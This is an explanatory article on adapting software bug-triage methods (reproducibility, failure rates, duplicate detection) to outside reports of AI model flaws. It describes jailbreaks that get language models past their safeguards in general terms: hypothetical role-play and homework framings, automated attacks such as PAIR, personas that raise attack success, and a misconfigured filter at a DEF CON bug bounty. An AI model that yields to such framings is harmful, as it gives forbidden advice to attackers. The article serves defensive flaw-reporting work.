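# Deduplicating and Triaging AI Model Flaw Reports with Methods from Software Bug Triage

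## Bug reports, model flaw reports and the decisions a triager makes

Bug triage is the sorting of problem reports sent to a software project. Before a programmer starts a repair, a triager decides whether the report describes a real fault, whether an earlier report already covers it, how serious the fault is and who should deal with it. Large projects do this work in a bug tracker, a shared database with one record per report. Bugzilla, a free tracker that Mozilla and Eclipse use, is among the best known. Researchers have used its records for about two decades to automate parts of the triager's job.

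AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now have a similar queue of outside reports about their systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one shared reporting form, compared twelve reporting channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. These forms resemble bug reports closely enough that bug triage methods might work on them, but that depends on the assumptions behind a bug report, which are easiest to see by following one.

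### A bug report and what becomes of it

The old *Bug Writing Guidelines* for Bugzilla use a browser crash from March 2002 as their model report. The reporter first lists the steps: open any web page, hold down the mouse button, and drag the pointer to the bottom of the window. The reporter then describes the crash under "actual results", with a trace of the program's function calls, and writes under "expected results" that the window should scroll and select the text. The report also gives the build and platform (15 March, Mac OS 9.0) and notes that the same day's build crashes on Windows NT 4.0 as well. These details let anyone with such a machine reproduce the crash.

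Besides this description, a bug report has fields that the tracker can sort on. Bugzilla's *Understanding a Bug* lists a one-sentence summary, the product and the component within it, the affected version, the hardware and operating system, and the person responsible for the fix. Two more fields, severity and priority, are easy to confuse. Severity is how bad the problem is, from "blocker" (the application is unusable) down to "trivial", while priority, from P1 to P5, is how soon someone should work on it. According to Mozilla's *BMO/UserGuide/BugFields*, people who file bugs should not set severity; staff set it and use it as one factor in deciding priority. Eclipse report 542516, from December 2018, has product "Platform", component "SWT" (the library that draws Eclipse's windows and buttons), version 4.8, severity "major" and priority P3. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (Zhang, Han and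 colleagues, 2022) reprints it beside records from two other trackers, Jira and GitHub, neither of which has a severity field like Bugzilla's.

In Mozilla's tracker a report begins as UNCONFIRMED. A user with the right permission can confirm it, which makes it NEW, and it becomes ASSIGNED when it reaches the proper person. Once someone has settled the matter the report is RESOLVED, and after quality-assurance staff have checked the result it is VERIFIED. A wrong resolution leads to REOPENED. Other organisations can rearrange these states, but most trackers need some version of the outcomes that Mozilla's *Bug Statuses* defines:

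| Resolution | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FIXED | A tested fix is in the code |
| INVALID | The problem is not a bug |
| WONTFIX | The problem is a bug, and nobody will ever fix it |
| DUPLICATE | An existing report covers exactly the same problem |
| WORKSFORME | Every attempt to reproduce the bug failed and the code gives no clue to it, or the bug once existed and no longer appears |
| INCOMPLETE | The report is too vague, or holds too little to tell whether the bug is still there |

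Eclipse bug report 542516 was eventually classed as a duplicate of report 530693. The report under which duplicates are filed, here 530693, is called the master report. Recognising a duplicate can take thousands of days and involve up to 230 comments and 75 people, according to earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite.

Under Firefox's current rules, given in Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla*, a defect counts as triaged once it has a real component and a severity. Each component has a named triage owner. Teams skim new bugs daily for security problems, and they aim to triage every bug, or have it under active investigation, within a week. If a report lacks steps to reproduce, the triager asks the reporter for them and may close the report as INCOMPLETE if no answer comes.

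### Six reports about a language model

Suppose that the triage team of an AI developer opens its queue one morning and finds these:

- R1: a role-play framing gets the model to give advice in forbidden category X. The evidence is one screenshot.
- R2: the same framing in Portuguese gets advice in forbidden category Y in 3 of 10 attempts.
- R3: a plain request, presented as homework, gets category X in 1 of 20 attempts.
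- R4: R1's framing works on another company's model.
- R5: the assistant invents court citations.
- R6: since last week's update, answers mix languages.

R1, R2 and R4 describe a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards its developer put in place to prevent harmful output. R3 arguably does too, though its homework story barely disguises the request. The term "flaw" covers all six reports, including R5 and R6, which involve no attacker.

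Longpre and colleagues adapted their definition of a "flaw" from computer security. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software vulnerabilities at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Their definition keeps this wording but broadens the policy, which can concern safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the AI system.

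An incident, by contrast, means something has already gone wrong. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically, as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second.

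R5 is therefore a hazard until a lawyer relies on an invented case and a client is harmed, which would make it an incident. R6 may never harm anyone, but it is still a flaw if the developer's stated or implied policy is to answer English questions in English. "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms because it requires neither a malicious user nor harm.

The term "flaw" in this sense goes back to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). The CVE programme, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A report that a hiring model treats one group unfairly does not fit that definition. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design", and a procedure for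 reporting it. The vendor publishes a card that states the system's purpose and limits. A submitter sends sample inputs along with outputs that the system should not have produced. The vendor checks that the samples support the report, then that the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. The vendor may also object that the samples are statistically unrepresentative. If the vendor rejects the report, the submitter can appeal to an independent panel.

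Under this definition, the same output can be a flaw in one product and acceptable in another. If a developer releases a base model without protections and the model's card says so, a successful jailbreak is not a reportable flaw. If a vendor pairs a model with a hate-speech detector and promises in the system's card to block hate speech, a single hateful answer contradicts the card. But the vendor writes the card, and could put R1 out of scope by listing role-play jailbreaks as a known problem that it has no plan to solve within the year. Cattell and colleagues foresee some of this, and add the panel and a clause that brings widespread uses into scope even if the vendor never planned for them. The later wording includes "implicit" policies, which leaves a vendor less room to exclude problems but requires someone to say what the implicit policy is.

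### Why the same prompt gets different answers

R2 and R3 come with fractions, which the report of the 2002 crash did not need. The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary the model computes a score $z_i$ for how well that token would continue the text so far. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the spread:

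$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In a toy case, the first token has only two candidates, one that opens a refusal (score 3) and one that opens a compliant answer (score 1). The compliant token has a probability of about 12% at temperature $T=1$, about 27% at $T=2$ and less than 2% at $T=0.5$. The first token matters a good deal because every later token depends on the text before it, and an answer that begins by complying tends to continue that way. A prompt therefore has a failure rate, which is the probability that it produces the reported misbehaviour when sent to a given system configuration. The count of 1 in 20 in R3 is a rough estimate of that rate.

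At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should remove all randomness, but answers from commercial services still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to changes in batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The order matters because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Other people's traffic can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the software picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Thinking Machines Lab also ran the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one graphics processor and got identical results each time, which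 is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in random order.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can also change a model's responses, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. Developers can remove this variation if they accept slower responses. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that repeats its output exactly, even above temperature 0 if the user fixes the random seed, with an average slowdown of about 34%. An outside reporter cannot choose whether a company runs its service this way.

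A reporter also never tests a model alone. The answers depend on a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede the user's message), classifiers that screen prompts or answers, default settings and the serving software, any of which can change while the model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes outside the model: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning once a session had sat idle for an hour, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of answers. Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal user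 feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

R6 also has a close precedent. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how, in August 2025, a misconfigured server at Anthropic began to assign high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. Engineers rolled the change back on 2 September. Two other serving bugs overlapped with this one, and one of those two affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's engineers as describing "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

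### The four decisions and what they assume

A triager of either kind of report must decide whether it is valid, whether it is new, how serious it is and who is responsible for it. In software, each decision relies on the assumption that the fault is deterministic, located in the code and removable by a patch. That assumption holds often enough for trackers to rely on it, but there are exceptions. CERT/CC counts configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes of vulnerabilities, and Mozilla fixed a Firefox bug about slow page loading even though, according to its summary, it occurred only "50/50".

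A triager can usually tell whether the 2002 crash is real by repeating the steps once. A triager who sends R3's prompt once will probably see a refusal and be tempted to close the report as WORKSFORME. Mozilla's definition of that label also requires that reading the code gives no clue about the bug. That requirement doesn't prevent a mistaken closure here, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a function. The triager may also be testing a different system from the one the reporter used, and users of a hosted model often cannot see its version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the access channel (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

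A report is also valid only if people agree that the behaviour is wrong. A crash is plainly wrong, but models are expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is of little use but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. They add that some outputs are unacceptable even once. R3, with a rate of 1 in 20, could describe an ordinary error or an intolerable one, depending on what category X is.

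It is easier to define what counts as a new problem when a fault has a location in the code. Two reports of the same crash lead to the same faulty lines, and one repair closes both. The model flaw reports R1 and R2 share a framing but differ in language and forbidden category, while R1 and R3 share only the category. A triager has no faulty lines to compare when deciding which pair, if either, describes a single problem.

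Bugzilla's severity scale likewise suits a fault with a consistent effect. The harm in R1 depends on how often the framing works, what the advice makes possible and who is asking. A rare failure on a prompt that thousands of ordinary users type could do more damage than a reliable trick that few people know.

A software triager finds a bug's owner by picking a component. R6 might belong to the engineers who run the servers, as it did in 2025, whoever edits the system prompt, or the people who trained the model, and a triager can't tell which from its text. R4 belongs at least partly to another company, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors.

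Software bug triage fits AI models least well when it comes to fixes. In software, FIXED means that a tested change is in the code. Cattell and colleagues note that fixing a model may mean retraining it, altering its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. They propose that vendors keep the evidence from every accepted report and rerun it periodically. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if a specific, feasible technical change could fix it and it is also reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable and open to harmful exploitation. Nearly every other problem with a model's behaviour is a "behavioral flaw", which Transluce judges case by case, partly because some such flaws are unsolved scientific problems. The few safeguard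 weaknesses that count as security vulnerabilities include universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. R1 would probably count as a behavioural flaw on its own, but together with R2 and R4 it starts to look like a universal jailbreak.

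## When a failing output is a reproducible flaw

### Software bugs that nobody can reproduce

Software teams often fail to reproduce a reported bug, even though most programs are far more predictable than a language model. In *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014) examined 188,319 reports from five open-source projects, including Firefox and Eclipse, and one private company. Developers had marked 17% of the reports as non-reproducible at some point, ranging from 4% at the company to 28% for Firefox. These non-reproducible reports stayed active almost three months longer on average than other reports, and only 3% of them were eventually marked FIXED.

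The researchers then read 1,643 of the non-reproducible reports to find out why the attempts had failed:

| Why nobody could reproduce the bug | Share |
|---|---|
| Another repair had already removed it | 45% |
| The developer's setup differed from the reporter's | 24% |
| The report lacked necessary details | 14% |
| Reporter and developers expected different behaviour | 12% |
| The failure occurred at random | 3% |
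| Other reasons, such as a reporter's mistake | 2% |

These percentages are rough. The sample includes all 643 non-reproducible reports from the private company, which therefore supplies 39% of the sample despite having only 2% of such reports. Some intermittent bugs may also be counted in other rows, since a developer who sees no failure cannot easily tell whether the cause is chance or a difference in setup.

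Randomness is a minor cause in this table, but it affects nearly every report about a language model. The more common causes apply to models too. For example, a triager who first looked for the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers a week after Anthropic's rollback would probably have found nothing, although the reports were correct. Closing a report too early can leave a serious flaw unfixed. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues describe how Facebook's engineers set aside a report of a vulnerability that let anyone post on other users' walls, because the report lacked the technical detail they needed to reproduce the problem.

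Engineers call a fault that comes and goes a Mandelbug. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) defines it as a fault whose activation, or whose spread from a first internal error to a visible failure, depends on the system's environment. A typical example is a race condition, where a program fails only if two of its threads run in an order the programmer did not foresee. A Bohrbug, the opposite, causes a failure every time under the same well-defined conditions, like the 2002 browser crash. Some Mandelbugs depend on how long the program has been running. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because a timing error in its computer had grown with every hour since the last reboot.

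The usual remedy is to change the environment by repeating the failed action, restarting the program or switching to a second copy of it. This might help the users behind R6, the report of mixed languages, if only some servers are faulty and the next request reaches a healthy one. It doesn't protect against a jailbreak, because an attacker who uses R2's framing wants the failure and can repeat the prompt until it occurs.

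Automated tests have a similar problem. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the code. Many teams rerun a failed test two or three times and accept the change if any run passes, because they assume the test is at fault. With a language model, this policy would hide almost every intermittent flaw. Suppose a developer turns R3's prompt, the homework request, into a safety test that the model fails 1 time in 20. The model would pass at least one of three runs 99.99% of the time. The developer should still rerun the test, but has to count the failures instead of keeping the best result.

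### From "does it reproduce?" to a failure rate

If a prompt has failure rate $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the triager needs $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ runs:

| Failure rate | Chance that 1 run shows a failure | Chance that 10 runs show one | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
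|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 9 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

A triager who tries R3 ten times will more likely than not see ten refusals, even if the reporter's rate of 1 in 20 is correct.

Clean runs limit how high the failure rate can plausibly be. If $n$ runs produce no failures, the highest failure rate $p$ that would give this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. For small $p$, this is close to $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (the rule of three gives 30%), and 300 clean runs with a rate of up to about 1%.

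When some runs do fail, the triager can put a confidence interval around the observed share $\hat p$. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small samples and rare events. For R3 it gives a range from −5% to 15%, and a negative failure rate makes no sense. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for 95\% confidence}$$

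The 95% Wilson interval is 0.9% to 24% for R3's 1 failure in 20, and 11% to 60% for R2's 3 in 10. If the transcripts are genuine, both reports establish that the flaw exists, but neither shows precisely how common it is. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, observe that few benchmark studies try to quantify this uncertainty, partly because repeated experiments take time and money.

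Now suppose the triager runs R2's prompt ten times and gets no failures, where the reporter got three in ten. The reporter may still be right. A prompt with a 30% failure rate would produce ten clean runs only 3% of the time, but the 30% is itself an estimate from ten runs. If the true rate is 11%, at the bottom of the reporter's interval, ten clean runs happen about 31% of the time.

Fisher's exact test compares the two samples without requiring either failure rate to be known. It assumes that both people tested the same system, so the three failures could have fallen anywhere among the twenty runs. Of the 1,140 ways to choose three runs out of twenty, 120 put all three in the reporter's sample, a probability of 10.5%. All three failures are just as likely to fall in the triager's sample, so the two-sided p-value is 0.21. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the two results do not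 contradict each other. With 20 clean runs instead of ten, the p-value would be 0.03, and the triager would have reason to suspect that the two had tested different systems. The triager should choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the p-value looks convincing makes false alarms more common.

Another reason to run the prompt afresh, instead of adding the reporter's runs to the total, is that people report prompts that failed and may have tried many others first. Suppose a reporter tests 50 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one prompt fails three or more times is 44%, and the triager is likely to receive that one. If it failed three times, the reporter would honestly report a failure rate of 30%, six times the true rate.

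### What changes between one run and the next

These calculations assume that every run is an independent draw from the same system. Whether that holds depends on where the variation comes from.

The most familiar source of variation is the random choice of tokens. A fixed seed makes those choices repeat, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, it does not remove the numerical differences that make answers vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on how many requests the server handles together, all 1,000 responses were the same.

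A model's output can change in wording without changing in result. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. The size of the effect also varies between models. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. The outputs matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Exact matching is a strict test, since a changed comma counts as a difference. The dangerous cases for a triager are prompts where the model is almost equally likely to refuse or comply, because a rounding difference can then change the whole answer.

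Caching can also change a model's output. To save work, servers keep intermediate results from the start of a conversation and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect by sending one request at a time, with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, on 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. With the cache off, repeated runs produced identical tokens. With it on, Qwen2.5-7B's results differed from the uncached ones in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits each. These shares are high partly because each task involves about ten requests, so one changed token can change everything that follows. On a separate set of mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

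Batch and cache effects fit the definition of a Mandelbug. The output is fully determined once the other requests in the batch and the contents of the cache are known, but the reporter can see neither. These effects can also invalidate the calculations in the previous section, because ten requests at temperature 0 to an idle test server may all follow the same numerical path and give the triager one observation instead of ten.

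A developer can remove these effects on its own test server, and the resulting slowdown has shrunk quickly. *LLM-42*, from January 2026, describes a setup in which a single request for deterministic output cut the server's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why such output is largely confined to debugging and verification. By November, Xin and colleagues had a system that took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. Triage is a kind of debugging, so even the slower versions could be useful for it. Exact replay lets engineers examine the failing answer as often as they like, but it doesn't show how often customers will get that answer, and at temperature 0 a deterministic server makes a prompt fail either always or never. To estimate the failure rate, the triager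 has to use customers' settings.

Those settings can change without notice, so a report needs a date and time. They can also change on different dates for different users, as they did with Claude Code in spring 2026, when two people running the same prompt on the same afternoon could have been testing different systems.

A flaw report also needs the system prompt, if there is one. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models against three automated ways of generating jailbreaks, keeping the finished jailbreak prompts fixed and changing only the system prompt. Five system prompts gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and none was meant to affect safety. Against Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded 2% of the time without a personality and 58% with the conscientious one. The success rate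 of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% without a personality to as little as 2% with one. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious prompt added only 4 and 0 percentage points to the success rates of the other two attacks.

The models in this experiment are small and several are years old, so the size of the effect may differ in current commercial systems. But the experiment ran at temperature 0 and held the other settings constant, so sampling is unlikely to explain differences this large. If R1's reporter used a companion app that gives the model a personality, a triager who tries the same words in a plain chat window could measure a very different failure rate.

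Small changes to the reporter's wording also matter. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrases, and even format changes that preserved the meaning, substantially altered model performance. A failure rate applies only to the exact prompt tested, so a triager who corrects the spelling is testing a new prompt. It makes sense to measure the original first, then test a handful of paraphrases separately. If a prompt fails every time but none of its paraphrases ever fail, the flaw is narrow. If R3's request fails about 1 time in 20 however the user phrases it, the flaw is broader, although its rate is lower.

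### When the judge is the one that varies

A triager who runs a prompt 299 times will probably have another language model, the judge, label each answer harmful or acceptable rather than read all 299. The judge may also sample its output at random, in which case it can label the same answer differently each time.

The main experiment in *The Great Pretender* shows how much this matters. Monteuuis and colleagues used four automated jailbreak methods against five open models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful text, served as judges. The usual attack success rate counts a prompt as successful after one harmful verdict. The researchers proposed a stricter rule under which all of $k$ verdicts must be harmful. If $r_j$ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 for an acceptable one, the prompt's score is

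$$r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

so that a single acceptable verdict brings it down to 0. When they went from one verdict to ten, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge that they tried. One attack, PAIR, went from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

The experiment measured how often the judge's verdicts on the same material varied. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the fall in the success rate disappeared, and ten verdicts gave exactly the same rate as one. If the model under attack had been writing a fresh answer for each verdict, some of those answers would presumably have been refusals, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The researchers also attribute the fall entirely to randomness in the judge. However, the paper's abstract presents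 it as what happens when a prompt "needs to succeed on more than one attempt", which could naturally be read as proof that many jailbreaks work only some of the time.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the paper describes its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in an appendix. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose seven of ten answers are clearly harmful and three are borderline, with an even chance of either label. A single round of verdicts can give a rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. Under the ten-verdict rule, each borderline answer has about one chance in a thousand of counting as harmful, so the rate is almost always 70%.

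Setting the judge's temperature to 0 gives a stable number with less compute, but the judge's labels can still be wrong. An answer that the judge finds harmful with a probability of 51% will now get the label "harmful" every time, so a triager can't see that the case was close.

### Rare failures in a system that many people use

The rule of $k$ harmful verdicts may help screen out borderline labels, but it would be a poor test of whether a flaw is real. If the model writes a fresh answer each time and the judge makes no mistakes, a prompt with failure rate $p$ passes with probability $p^k$. A jailbreak that works nine times out of ten would pass a ten-run test only 35% of the time. R2, which has a 30% failure rate, would pass about six times in a million. Yet an attacker, who may need only one forbidden answer, has a 97% chance of getting at least one from R2 in ten tries.

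The mismatch is worse for flaws that ordinary users meet by accident. If a model gives a dangerously wrong dose for a common medicine once in 10,000 answers, and people ask about it a million times a day, about 100 of them will get the wrong dose every day. A rule that requires ten failures in a row will never flag this flaw, and a triager would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. After 3,000 clean runs, by the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 wrong answers a day. Because users run the prompt far more often than any test team can, their reports may be the first sign of such a flaw. A triager who closes those reports after ten clean runs is discarding better evidence than the runs provide.

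Counting any single failure as proof of a flaw can mislead developers because judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly labels 2% of acceptable answers as harmful will produce about six false alarms in 299 runs of a prompt that never fails. A person should read every answer the judge flags, which is manageable with only six. The severity of a confirmed but rare failure depends on its rate, the amount of use and the possible harm.

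### Single failures and systematic flaws at DEF CON

A public contest in August 2024 tested these questions in practice. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes the contest, a bug bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas for OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

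The organisers used the definition of a flaw from Cattell and colleagues, so a report had to show that OLMo's behaviour violated its documentation. For that purpose, they wrote a model card with deliberately lofty claims. They stated that OLMo supported all common uses of language models and that a companion model, WildGuard, would filter out harmful requests and answers. The panel assessed each report for significance (whether the problem was important), evidence (whether the data supported the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour contradicted the card).

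The panel treated each report as a small scientific paper that needed peer review. It could not review all 200 thoroughly in two days, so it fully reviewed only those that passed a series of quicker checks. The panel returned most reports at the first check. The most common reason was that the submitter had shown one example of a failure the panel already knew could happen, without showing that it happened systematically.

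This distinction frustrated people used to software security, where one working exploit is enough. One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, began by submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards. The panel could not tell whether each one revealed a pattern or had succeeded by chance. During the first day, the panel introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure.

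The small payments kept people interested but also rewarded the wrong work, because jailbreaks are easy to vary and participants could mass-produce them for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreak prompts and required evidence of a more general failure. The security engineer was annoyed again, but after several conversations with the panel started to build systematic cases. These earned two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, out of total winnings of $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that this participant would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. They recommend that developers aim for systematic violations and offer limited recognition for single examples. One participant's story is weak evidence for a general pricing policy, but paying per prompt predictably produces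 many easily made jailbreaks.

Another participant, a policy researcher, read the card more closely. If OLMo supported all common uses, it supported legal advice, and the researcher showed that it readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. This is close to R5, the report of made-up court citations. The panel accepted the report and changed the card to say that OLMo was not suitable for legal advice. The Allen Institute had already said so in other documentation that the participants did not have. The model behaved as before. The revised card may warn careful developers who build on OLMo, but it does little for people who never read it.

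While processing the reports, the panel also discovered a mistake in its own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system was supposed to return a guaranteed refusal, but the organisers had configured it to send the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. OLMo did not always refuse, which made jailbreaks easier, and many of the reports reflected this directly or indirectly. The participants could not see how the two models were connected. The failures they found were real and reproducible, but some apparent model weaknesses came from the connection between the models. A failure rate measured on this system was therefore weak evidence of how OLMo and WildGuard would perform when connected as intended.

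The contest's most useful tool for triage was a complete log of every prompt and output. Because the software recorded everything, participants could not show the panel only the runs that had failed. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. The software did not let participants label each output as, say, safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their labels in free text. The automatic scoring tools on offer caused more confusion than they removed. McGregor and colleagues consider manual labelling the most powerful single improvement they could make.

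None of the panel's three criteria was a number, and "systematic" remained a matter of judgement. The failure rate can make it more precise. A report of a single prompt is a claim about that prompt's failure rate. A report of a systematic flaw is a claim about a class of prompts, for example that the filter misses a certain kind of request whenever it is written as a poem. To support the second claim, the reporter should choose a set of prompts from the class before seeing the results, run each several times and report all the outcomes. The number of different prompts matters most. Thirty runs each of ten prompts are not 300 independent observations, because all the runs of one prompt share its peculiarities.

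### The minimum evidence for a report

For a triager to estimate a failure rate, a flaw report should contain:

- the whole conversation as text, including earlier turns and any uploaded files, with the complete output;
- the number of attempts and the number of failures, along with roughly how many other prompts the reporter tried first;
- the model and version as far as the reporter can see them, the website or app, any system prompt, persona or changed settings, and the date and time;
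- the policy or published claim that the output violates, and who or what judged that it does;
- for a claim about a class of prompts, the full list of prompts and the results for each.

Few ordinary users will supply all of this, and a developer that insisted on it would lose reports like R5 and R6. A user who notices an invented citation once should not have to repeat the prompt 59 times. The developer can do that easily, and may be able to recover the version and settings from its own logs if it knows when the conversation happened. The reporter only has to supply the text of the conversation, where and when it took place, and a sentence about what is wrong. R1 does not meet even this standard because it contains only a single screenshot. The triager should ask for the text before drawing any conclusion from a failed attempt to reproduce the output by retyping the conversation. If an output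 is unacceptable even once, a genuine transcript is enough to accept the report, and repeated runs are needed only to find out how widespread the problem is.

If none of the runs fail, the label WORKSFORME omits most of what the triager has learned. A better entry for R3 would be "0 failures in 59 runs, production settings, 5 December; rate probably below 5%". This entry allows that the reporter may still be right, and it gives the next triager a number to compare with similar reports.

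## What makes two flaw reports duplicates

A triager who has confirmed that R1, R2 and R3 are real still has to decide how many problems they describe. In software triage, reports count as duplicates if fixing one shared fault resolves them all.

### How software projects count faults

The CVE programme needs a strict version of this rule because it gives each publicly known vulnerability a single identifier. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), vulnerabilities should have separate identifiers if they are "independently fixable". If a program writes past the end of its allotted memory only after a number in it has grown too large to store, the two errors count as one vulnerability. Products that share the faulty code also share the identifier. If the person assigning identifiers cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, the default is one identifier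 for both.

The CVE programme used to count vulnerabilities by type. Several memory overflows in the same version of a program got one identifier, because the developer had made a single conceptual mistake in not expecting overlong input. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, objected that "type" could mean the cause, the impact or the method of attack, and that security experts had never agreed on one meaning. It proposed counting flaws separately if they could be fixed independently, and estimated that this would save about 10% of processing time. The current rules use that criterion but leave its interpretation to the assigner's judgement.

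Ordinary bug trackers are less strict. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) counts two reports as duplicates if they share either a failure, which is what the user sees, or a defect, which is the error in the code. One defect can cause several failures that look unrelated. Two reports can also have the same text without being duplicates. Eclipse's tracker held 55 reports titled "4.0 Porting Guide" with identical descriptions, and developers had marked only one as a duplicate. The reporters had filed them under different components to reach different teams.

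### Five criteria for model flaws

For model flaws, a triager has to choose what "the same problem" means. The table shows how five possible criteria apply to R1 to R5, assuming that R4's reporter pasted R1's prompt unchanged into the other company's model and that R1's developer relies on refusal training alone.

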